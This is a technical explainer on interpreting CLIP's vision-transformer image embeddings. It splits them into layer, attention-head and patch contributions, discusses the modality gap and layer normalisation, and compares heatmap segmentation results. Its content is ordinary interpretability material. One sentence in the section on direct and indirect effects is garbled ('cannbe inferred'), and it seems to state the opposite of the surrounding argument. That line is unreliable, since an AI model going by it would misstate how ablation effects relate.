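# Decomposing CLIP image representations into components that text can describe

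## CLIP, its joint image-text space and the parts of its image encoder

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a word or sentence into a vector of the same length. Training places both kinds of vector in one joint space, so that a photograph of a dog is closer to the text "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a frog". Developers use these vectors to classify pictures, search for them by description and guide image generators.

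An image embedding, the vector CLIP outputs for a picture, is hard to interpret because no single number in it stands for "dog" or "outdoors". Decomposing the embedding means breaking it into pieces that people can describe in words. The joint space makes this practical because each piece is a vector in the same space as the embeddings of words, so a researcher can check which words have embeddings that point in the same direction. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for the image encoder's attention heads and for regions of the picture. Later work on the encoder's neurons and weights builds on that paper.

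### Training on captioned images

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI never released this dataset. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, most replications therefore use the open LAION collections, and much of the research on CLIP's internals examines these replications rather than OpenAI's models.

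CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words occurred, regardless of order. Replacing word prediction with a matching task made learning another four times more efficient. Each training step of the matching task takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every text, and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones.

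The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Write $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ for the embedding of an image $I$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ for the embedding of a text $t$. With $u$ and $v$ as short names for these two vectors, their similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

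Writing $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its text, scaled to length 1, the quantity that training minimises for a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

averaged with the same expression for matching texts to images. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all those in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is itself a learned number, and in CLIP it ended at 1/100. At that value a lead of only 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one caption about 2.7 times as probable as another. Because each similarity counts only relative to the others in the batch, the loss does not require a matching image and text to have nearly the same embedding.

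### Classifying without further training

CLIP can also classify images by matching them to text. Suppose a user wants to sort pictures into dogs, frogs and cars. The user embeds "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a frog" and "a photo of a car", embeds each picture, and picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. If the similarities for one picture were 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, dividing them by the temperature would give scores of 27, 25 and 20, which convert to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.1%. The prediction would be "dog". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on labelled examples of the classes. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of pictures the model classifies correctly this way. The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

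The wording of the text prompt affects how CLIP classifies an image. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture that CLIP classifies correctly as a dog with the template "a photo of a" but wrongly as a frog with "photograph of the". Changing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. The direction for "dog" in the joint space thus depends partly on phrasing, and so does any label a researcher obtains by comparing vectors with texts.

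### The vision transformer, from pixels to embedding

OpenAI built several CLIP image encoders, and the decomposition methods mostly concern those that are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted this design from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The running example here is ViT-L/14, where L means "large" and 14 is the width and height of each image patch in pixels.

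The encoder first divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, arranged in a 16 by 16 grid. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers called a token. The encoder adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks where in the picture the patch came from. It also puts an extra token, the class token, in front of the others. The class token starts out the same for every picture and its final state becomes the image embedding, so any information the embedding holds about a particular picture must have reached the class token from the patches.

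Attention heads do that moving. Each of the 24 layers has 16 of them, working in parallel. For the class token, a head computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for every token $i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs

$$\sum_{i=0}^{256} \alpha_i\, W_{VO}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the current vector of token $i$ and $W_{VO}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head and stays the same for all pictures. The weights determine which patches the head draws on, and the matrix determines what it takes from them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that these two operations are separable, and that the heads of a layer simply add their outputs together. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, give the example of a head that draws on a patch showing an apple and passes on its redness. The weights select the apple,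 and the matrix extracts the colour.

After the heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes every token separately and so moves no information between patches. Each MLP in ViT-L/14 has 4,096 neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the token's vector, then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the token's vector.

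Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrite a token. They add their outputs to it, and the running total is what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The class token at the end is therefore its starting vector plus everything that 24 attention blocks and 24 MLPs have added. A last linear map, the projection, shortens the result from 1,024 numbers to the 768 of the joint space. Since projecting a sum gives the same result as summing the projections, each addition has its own image in the joint space, its contribution to the embedding. (Normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors before each block and before the projection, complicate the bookkeeping without breaking it.)

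| Part of ViT-L/14 | Size |
|---|---|
| Patches | 256, each 14 × 14 pixels |
| Tokens | 257, including the class token |
| Length of a token's vector | 1,024 |
| Layers | 24, numbered 0 to 23 |
| Attention heads | 16 per layer, 384 in total |
| MLP neurons | 4,096 per layer, 98,304 in total |
| Length of the image embedding | 768 |

L22H8 means head 8 in layer 22, with both counts starting at zero, so this head is in the second-to-last layer. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled it "Letters" in their 2023 paper because the texts that best described its output included "A photo with the letter V" and similar sentences for F, D, T and X. They used a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, rather than OpenAI's model. The OpenCLIP model was trained on two billion LAION image-text pairs and has a zero-shot accuracy of 75.25% on ImageNet.

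### Direct effects, indirect effects and ablation

A head in layer 10 affects the embedding both directly and through later layers. The vector it adds to the class token stays in the sum and reaches the projection unchanged, which is the head's direct effect. Layers 11 to 23 also take that vector as part of their input, which changes their outputs. To measure the total effect, a researcher alters the head's output, recomputes the rest of the network, and records how much the embedding changes. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) calls this total change the indirect effect, a slightly misleading name because the total includes the direct effect.

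The indirect effect cannbe inferred from the direct effect. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector $v$ at some layer does not simply add $v$ to the final state, because every later layer responds non-linearly to the altered input. The additive structure of the residual stream describes a single completed run of the network and does not guarantee how the network would behave after a change.

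Researchers usually measure either effect by ablation, which means disabling a component and observing what gets worse. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of images. The average is a better substitute than zero because a component may add much the same vector to every image, and the rest of the network may depend on that constant even though it carries no information about any particular image. The average keeps the constant and removes only what differs between images. The drop in zero-shot accuracy measures the direct effect if the researcher replaces the output only in the final sum, and the indirect effect if the researcher replaces it inside the running network, so that later layers recompute.

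A small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a component does nothing. In the first kind of test, the component may affect the output through later layers, as CLIP's MLPs largely do. In the second, other components may compensate for the loss, which is known as self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so removing one reveals little. ImageNet accuracy also measures only what helps distinguish its classes, so removing a head that tracks the number of objects in a picture could have little effect on it.

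### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space, a separation called the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this gap using 5,000 captioned photographs. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the centres of the image and text groups were 0.82 apart.

Part of the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training begins. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of this starting point by training two small CLIP models from scratch. The gap in the ordinary model grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the other model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75.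 The starting point therefore contributes to the gap, but the training objective also produces one by itself.

Researchers still disagree about how it does so. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched pairs, the temperature, too little training and captions that carry less information than their images. Chowers and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The loss comes close to zero as soon as each image is nearer to its own caption than to any other, which can happen while all the captions sit at the same offset from their images. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training from two tight, separate clusters first flattens each cluster along the line between them and then aligns images and texts in every other direction, which leaves the offset in place. Measurements also show that the gap has a simple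 shape. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined CLIP and the related SigLIP models on several datasets and found that a single direction accounts for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres.

Deleting this direction does not necessarily improve the model, because the outcome depends on the operation and the task. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, subtracting the full average from images and from texts raised classification accuracy by 2.47 percentage points, while projecting out only this direction and rescaling the vectors lowered it by 9.14.

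The gap between image and text embeddings causes two problems when describing images with words. First, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) observed in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* that two images, or two captions, typically have a clearly positive cosine similarity, while an image and a caption have one closer to zero. A low similarity between an image and a word therefore does not mean the word is wrong, and is informative only when compared with the same image's similarity to other words. Second, a sum of word embeddings with positive weights, such as those for "dog", "grass" and "frisbee", stays among the text embeddings. It cannot reach an image embedding unless the gap is corrected first, for instance by subtracting the average image embedding from each image and the average text embedding from each text. The gap has less effect on methods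 that study how a contribution varies between images, because a constant offset does not change that variation.

### Three different things to name

Researchers label CLIP's vectors with words for three purposes, and the written labels look alike. A photograph of a snowy street with a shop sign can serve as an example.

The name given to a component, usually an attention head, describes the kind of property it generally adds to embeddings. For example, the name "letters" for L22H8 summarises the head's output over many pictures. We cannot tell from the name alone whether the shop sign has letters on it, or which ones.

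A neuron's name describes only the concepts toward which the neuron pushes the embedding when it is strongly active, which is rare. Gandelsman and colleagues found in 2024 that a single neuron matters for fewer than 2% of images, and that its concepts are often unrelated, such as ships and cars. One neuron in a smaller CLIP model was labeled "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". If it is active for the street scene, the snow is the likely reason, but we can't confirm that from the list alone.

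The third task is to find which concepts make up the embedding of one picture. The result might be "snow, street, shop", with a weight for each word. Bhalla and colleagues produce such lists, with 7 to 20 concepts in the examples they show. A list of concepts does not identify the head or neuron that supplied "snow". Readers can check the list against the photograph, whereas a name for a head or neuron needs testing on many pictures.

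## Splitting an image embedding into layer, head and patch contributions

A researcher names an attention head by summarising the vectors it adds to image embeddings, so the first step is to compute those vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues showed in 2023 how to do this from the encoder's existing computations, without further training. The researcher runs the model on an image, records what each part adds to the class token, and projects each addition separately into the joint image-text space.

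### Unrolling the layers

Let $Z^l$ be the set of all 257 token vectors as they enter layer $l$, with $l$ running from 0 to 23 in ViT-L/14. A layer updates the tokens twice, through its attention block, written MSA for "multi-head self-attention", and then through its MLP:

$$\hat{Z}^l = Z^l + \text{MSA}^l(Z^l), \qquad Z^{l+1} = \hat{Z}^l + \text{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)$$

Substituting each layer's equations into the next gives the class token's final state as its starting vector plus 48 additions. Writing $[\cdot]_{cls}$ for the class token's vector and $P$ for the projection from 1,024 numbers to 768:

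$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=0}^{23} P\big[\text{MSA}^l(Z^l)\big]_{cls} + \sum_{l=0}^{23} P\big[\text{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)\big]_{cls}$$

The right-hand side has 49 vectors: one for the class token's starting value, 24 for the attention blocks and 24 for the MLPs. The starting value is the same for every image, so it cannot help tell images apart.

This equation is exact apart from normalization, which needs separate treatment. The 49 terms are worth studying because each is the output of one identifiable block. Exactness alone means little, since any vector can be written as a sum of 49 others in infinitely many ways. A researcher has to record the terms while the model runs, because they cannot be recovered from the 768 numbers of the finished embedding.

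### Dividing attention among heads and patches

The attention terms split further, because each is a sum over 16 heads and 257 tokens. Projecting a single term of this double sum gives the smallest unit of the decomposition:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l}$$

This vector is the contribution that token $i$ makes to the embedding through head $h$ of layer $l$. The index $i$ is 0 for the class token and 1 to 256 for the patches. ViT-L/14 produces 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 such vectors per image, or about 76 million numbers for a 768-dimensional embedding.

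Nobody inspects them one by one. Adding them up over the tokens gives one contribution per head, and adding them up over layers and heads gives one per token:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{256} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l=0}^{23}\sum_{h=0}^{15} c_{i,l,h}$$

The 384 head contributions and the 257 token contributions each sum to the attention part of the embedding. Head contributions help show what kind of property each head adds. Token contributions show where in the image the embedding's content comes from, and their similarities to a text form a heatmap when arranged in the 16 by 16 grid of patches. A researcher can also split one head's contribution by token to see which patches supply that head's output.

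Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that the token in a "patch contribution" is an input to the component, not a piece of the original image. By layer 20, a token that began as a patch of sky has passed through 20 attention blocks, each of which could add information from anywhere else in the picture. The contribution therefore belongs to a position in the grid, and its link to the pixels at that position has to be tested by experiment.

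The sum of the token contributions $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$ also omits the 24 MLP terms and the starting term. Gandelsman and colleagues at one point equate this sum with the whole embedding, but this is an approximation, which is more accurate the less the missing terms vary between pictures.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the joint space had two dimensions and an image embedding were the sum of three contributions: (0.5, 0.1) from head A, (0.3, −0.2) from head B and (−0.1, 0.4) from head C. The embedding would be (0.7, 0.3). For a text with embedding (1, 0), each head's share of the match is the dot product of its contribution with the text embedding: 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.1 for C. These shares add up to 0.7, the dot product of the whole image embedding with the text embedding. The two totals always agree because the dot product distributes over addition.

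Cosine similarity requires one more step, division by the embedding's length. The length of (0.7, 0.3) is about 0.76, so the cosine is 0.7 / 0.76, or about 0.92. Dividing each share by the same 0.76 splits the cosine into 0.66, 0.39 and −0.13. These figures describe the embedding as it is. They are poor predictions of what would happen without one of the heads, because removing a contribution also changes the length:

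| Head | Share of the dot product | Share of the cosine | Cosine without the head, old length kept | Cosine without the head, length recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.13 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

With the old length, removing C would give a cosine of 1.05, which is impossible. A has the largest share, but removing B does more damage.

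This difficulty doesn't arise when choosing between texts for a single image, because all the cosines are divided by the same image length. For example, a competing text with embedding (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.3 with the image embedding, so the original text leads by 0.4. Head A adds 0.4 to that lead, B adds 0.5, and C subtracts 0.5, even though C had the smallest share of the match with the original text. Zero-shot classification depends only on such differences, and the contributions add up to them exactly.

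### Layer normalization

The derivation so far ignores a step that most CLIP implementations apply just before the projection. Layer normalization shifts and rescales the class token's vector $x$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 1,024 entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because $\sigma$ depends on every entry of $x$, normalizing a sum does not give the same result as normalizing its parts and adding them.

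Gandelsman and colleagues get around this by running the model on the picture, recording $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and from then on treating them as fixed numbers. Normalization then amounts to a multiplication and a shift. They merge the multiplication into the projection $P$ and divide the shift equally among the $c_{i,l,h}$. With $x_i^{l,h}$ for the head's output before projection and $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, the corrected contribution in ViT-L/14 is

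$$c_{i,l,h} = P\left(\frac{\gamma}{s}\odot x_i^{l,h} \;-\; \frac{1}{98{,}688}\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{s}-\beta\right)\right)$$

The MLP terms and the starting term are multiplied by the same factors, and all the terms still add up to the embedding that the model produced. Language model researchers use the same technique. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes it as making normalization linear without changing the computed result.

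Dividing the shift equally among the contributions is a convention. One could instead subtract from each contribution its own mean, which would change the individual vectors slightly but not their sum. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that neighbouring layers could absorb subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$, and that the only non-linear step in LayerNorm is dividing by the standard deviation.

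Further normalization steps precede every attention block and every MLP. They don't complicate the calculation of direct effects, because the method uses each block's output as is. The only change is that the head formula must use the normalized token in place of $z_i^l$.

Fixing the scale hides how contributions affect one another. If one shrinks, the standard deviation usually shrinks too, and dividing by it makes all the others larger. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a form of self-repair, because normalization amplifies the contributions that remain after an ablation.

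Baroni and colleagues measured the error in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They estimated each attention head's effect on the score of the correct next token with the normalization scale fixed. They then subtracted the head's output, recomputed the normalization, and measured the actual change in the score. Over 1,000 text sequences, the estimated and actual effects differed on average by 49% of the average actual effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without layer normalization.

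That 49% does not carry over to CLIP's classifications, because GPT-2's scores change with the scale but cosine similarity does not depend on the embedding's length. Changing $\sigma$ multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, which cancels in the cosine except for the part of the embedding that comes from $\beta$. The fixed scale matters more when comparing the raw size of a head's contribution across images, because each image has its own $\sigma$.

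### Which parts carry the direct effect

There were 49 block terms and nearly 100,000 smaller ones, so Gandelsman and colleagues first had to find out which were worth labelling. In three OpenCLIP models, they mean-ablated terms in the final sum, replacing them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, and measured zero-shot accuracy on the same images. One test replaced all the MLP terms at once, and another replaced $c_{\text{token}}^{0}$, the part of the attention output that the class token takes from itself. The table gives accuracy in percent.

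| Model | Unchanged | MLP terms averaged | Class token's own term averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Replacing all 24 MLP terms of ViT-L/14 with their averages lowers accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. The same change lowers accuracy by 3.18 points in the smaller ViT-B/16, so the MLPs' direct effect is not equally negligible in every model. Unlike the contributions themselves, the accuracy losses are not additive. In ViT-B/16, averaging the class token's term as well as the MLP terms raises accuracy slightly, from 67.04% to 67.32%. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class scores highest, so the effects of two changes can partly cancel.

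The MLP vectors can be long even when the loss here is small, because mean ablation keeps their constant part. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues described the direct effects of the MLP layers as close to constant.

The 2023 paper averaged the attention blocks' terms cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until only the last four layers were left, then fell steeply as those were averaged too. In ViT-L/14 these are layers 20 to 23, whose 64 heads make up a sixth of the model's heads. In a stricter test, which averaged everything else, including the MLPs, and reduced each of the 64 heads to the part of its output that 60 text directions could express, accuracy was still 72.77%.

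Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged the layers of a CLIP ViT-B/16 in the opposite order, from last to first, and accuracy dropped quickly to zero. The early layers' direct effects therefore cannot replace those of the late layers. The forward order tests whether the model can do without the early layers' direct effects, and it can as long as the late ones are intact. When the backward test was run on vision models trained on ImageNet itself, accuracy declined more gradually, so such a sharp concentration in the late layers is not a general property of vision transformers.

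Attention contributes the most in several CLIP models. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, the 2024 paper found the largest direct effects in attention layers 9 to 11. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) repeated the comparison of class token, MLPs and attention on four CLIP vision transformers, and averaging the attention terms caused the largest loss.

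This concentration affects how to test individual heads. Suppose a researcher disables four late heads suspected of encoding some property and compares the result with disabling four heads picked at random from all 384. On average, five out of six random picks would come from the first 20 layers, where direct effects are small, so the suspected heads would stand out just because they are in late layers. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, which applies the decomposition to ViT-L/14, by drawing their random heads from the same layers as the suspected ones. They repeated the draw ten times.

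### Why a small direct effect does not make a layer unimportant

The decomposition attributes each piece of the embedding to the last component that wrote it to the class token, even though a late head works on token vectors that earlier layers have built up. If an MLP in layer 10 marked a patch as fur and a later head moved that information to the class token, the decomposition would attribute the whole effect to the head.

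An MLP processes all 257 tokens, but its direct effect includes only what it adds to the class token. What it adds to the 256 patch tokens can reach the embedding only through a later attention head. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the MLPs with the largest effects through later heads are in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects.

Altering a layer and rerunning the rest of the network shows how much the direct effect leaves out. In their work on *TOAST*, a method for shrinking vision transformers, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) replaced one whole layer of an OpenCLIP ViT-B, attention and MLP together, with a linear map fitted to approximate it, then ran the later layers on the result. The unmodified model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and an ImageNet accuracy of 70.21%.

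| Layer replaced by a linear map | Accuracy (%) | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.93 | 12.28 |
| 3 | 66.35 | 3.86 |
| 6 | 58.05 | 12.16 |
| 9 | 52.32 | 17.89 |
| 11 | 22.64 | 47.57 |

As with the direct effects, the last layer matters most. But replacing layer 1 lowers accuracy by over 12 points, even though averaging the direct effects of all the early attention layers at once barely changes it. The replacement was a fitted imitation of the layer, so deleting the layer would probably have lowered accuracy more. Replacing layer 3 does less harm than replacing layer 6, which does about as much as replacing layer 1, so the harm does not fall steadily with distance from the output.

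Disabling heads one at a time can understate how much an early layer matters, since the remaining heads may make up for the missing one. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) disabled each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model in turn and measured how well the model found pictures from descriptions. For most heads in the first three layers, mean recall (how often the right picture was among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over the three cutoffs) stayed near 80%. Disabling one head in layer 2 lowered it to 78.8%. The model and task differ from those in *TOAST*, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

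In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tried to trace contributions back through the layers by training substitutes for the MLPs of CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Each substitute rebuilds an MLP's output as a sum of terms, one from the MLP's own layer and one from every earlier layer, each based on a few active features. The rebuilt outputs had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the real ones. Most of the contribution came from the MLP's own layer for patch tokens, but was spread over many earlier layers for the class token.

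Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 source layers recovered the original accuracy, and removing the top one lowered it substantially. But these scores describe the trained substitutes, and a different substitute could match the same outputs while dividing the credit differently. The direct-effect sum avoids this ambiguity because every term comes from the model's own computation. However, it includes only what components write directly to the class token and doesn't trace those contributions back to earlier components.

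## Mapping which image regions move the embedding toward a text

A token contribution is a vector in the joint space, so a researcher can measure how far it moves the image embedding toward a given text. Gandelsman and colleagues do this for every patch and display the results as a heatmap. The score of patch $i$ for text $t$ is an inner product:

$$s_i(t) = \langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

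The score at each position is positive if the token there moved the embedding toward the text, and negative if it moved the embedding away. The class token has no position in the image, so the map leaves out its contribution.

### Subtracting the average map

Some patches can score high for almost any text, because text embeddings have a large component in common. To remove this bias, Gandelsman and colleagues compute a map for every ImageNet class description ("An image of a ..."), average these maps and subtract the average from the map they want. Since the inner product is linear, this is the same as subtracting the average text embedding $\bar{m}$ first:

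$$s_i(t) - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} s_i(t_k) = \langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},\, M_{\text{text}}(t) - \bar{m}\rangle$$

Suppose a patch of sky scores 0.030 for "dog" and averages 0.029 over all classes, while a patch of fur scores 0.020 and averages 0.005. The sky is brighter in the raw map. Subtracting each patch's average leaves 0.001 for the sky and 0.015 for the fur, so the fur becomes brighter.

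The map depends somewhat on the list of classes. ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds, so its average text embedding already leans toward dogs.

A threshold then turns the heatmap into an outline. Patches that score above it count as the object and the rest as background.

### Maps for two texts, or for a single head

Subtracting a second text's map from the first's shows which regions favour the first text over the second. The average map cancels out in the subtraction. The scores in the difference map add up to the part of the first text's lead over the second that comes from the patches. A region that fits both texts equally well is bright in both maps but close to zero in the difference. In Gandelsman and colleagues' examples, the regions that favour a text contain what that text describes and the other does not.

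Replacing $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$ with $c_{i,l,h}$ gives a map for one head. Each late head had 60 descriptive texts, and for a given picture the researchers made maps for the texts most and least similar to the head's output. For head L22H13, which tracks geographic location, the most similar text for one picture was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to that similarity showed the Eiffel Tower. A map summed over all heads could not have linked the tower to this head. The researchers judged the single-head maps by eye on a few pictures, so the Eiffel Tower example illustrates the head's label more than it tests it.

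### The 2023 segmentation test

Gandelsman and colleagues did measure the maps summed over all heads. They used ImageNet-Segmentation, 4,276 photographs from 445 categories in which people have marked the object's outline. The method receives the correct class name and has to separate the object from the background. The procedure comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), in which Chefer, Gur and Wolf explain a transformer's output by weighting its attention maps with gradients. It has three measures:

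- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the thresholded map assigns correctly to object or background. Chefer and colleagues set the threshold at the map's own mean.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that lie in both the predicted and the true region by the number that lie in at least one of them. The mean over object and background is mIoU.
- Mean average precision (mAP) needs no threshold. It ranks pixels by score and measures how well the object's pixels come ahead of the background's.

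When the object is small, a poor map can still have high pixel accuracy. Suppose an object covers 60 of 256 patches. A map that marks 80 patches, 50 of them correctly, has an accuracy of 84% and an mIoU of 68%. A map that marks nothing still has an accuracy of 77%, but its mIoU is only 38%.

The 2023 map reached a pixel accuracy of 75.21, an mIoU of 54.50 and an mAP of 81.61. The method of Chefer and colleagues reached 69.21, 47.47 and 78.29 when applied to CLIP. Their own paper reports higher scores of 79.70, 61.95 and 86.03, but for a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The scores therefore depend on the model as well as the explanation method.

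Later measurements of the 2023 map differ, mostly in mIoU. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) reports an mIoU of only 40.26 with a ViT-B/16 and a fixed threshold of 0.5, but an mAP of 81.4, almost the same as the original. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports an mIoU of 57.14 and an mAP of 82.89. mAP does not depend on a threshold, so the threshold probably explains much of the spread in mIoU, and mAP is the safer basis for comparison.

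The test is also a weak measure of whether a map responds to the text. Most of the pictures show one central object, so a method can score well by finding whatever stands out. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling et al., 2025) lists an mIoU of 69.44 for the attention maps of DINO, a vision model that takes no text.

### Newer heatmaps for CLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, also start from the sum over layers, but their image maps use only the last attention layer. The score of patch $i$ is

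$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the value vector, which holds the information that attention can take from the patch. The weight $w_c$ is a gradient that measures how much the image-text similarity would change with a small change in entry $c$ of the attention layer's output. The factor $\lambda_i$ measures how well the patch matches what the class token attends to, on a scale from 0 to 1. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero.

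Grad-ECLIP replaces the model's attention weights, which concentrate on very few patches, with looser weights $\lambda_i$. These cover more of the relevant region, but the scores no longer sum to a quantity the model computed. The ReLU also hides patches that move the embedding away from the text, whereas the 2023 map shows them.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether CLIP depends on the regions that their maps highlight. They deleted pixels in order of score, highest first, removing 0.5% of the picture in each of 100 steps, and recorded zero-shot accuracy at each step. They then repeated the test, inserting pixels in the same order. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The average accuracy during insertion minus the average during deletion was 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.070 for CLIPSurgery, the best of the seven other methods.

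They also measured localization on 12,419 pictures from a different ImageNet collection. Grad-ECLIP's highest-scoring point fell on the object in 89% of them, against 58% for CLIPSurgery. But CLIPSurgery's maps overlapped better with the object's outline (an IoU of 0.347 against 0.287). A map can therefore trace an object well without identifying the pixels that most affect the model's output. The seven methods did not include the 2023 map, so these results don't show how it compares with Grad-ECLIP.

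In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. They were right 67.6% of the time without Grad-ECLIP maps and 80.0% with them. Everyone did the round without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

LeGrad can be compared directly with the 2023 map. It takes the gradient of the similarity with respect to the attention weights in every layer, keeps the positive values and averages them. When Bousselham and colleagues erased the highest-scoring regions first, the two methods did about equally well. LeGrad did far better on OpenImagesV7, a collection of 36,702 photographs with 5,827 different labels. With ViT-L/14, it scored 47.69 on a version of mIoU that uses labelled points, against 21.73 for the 2023 map. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may again have disadvantaged the 2023 map.

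| Map, tested on ImageNet-Segmentation | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method on CLIP | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| 2023 map, original result | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| 2023 map, measured by Bousselham and colleagues | 73.01 | 40.26 | 81.40 |
| LeGrad on CLIP | 77.52 | 58.66 | 82.49 |
| DINO attention, no text | 81.97 | 69.44 | 86.12 |
| ConceptAttention on an image generator | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

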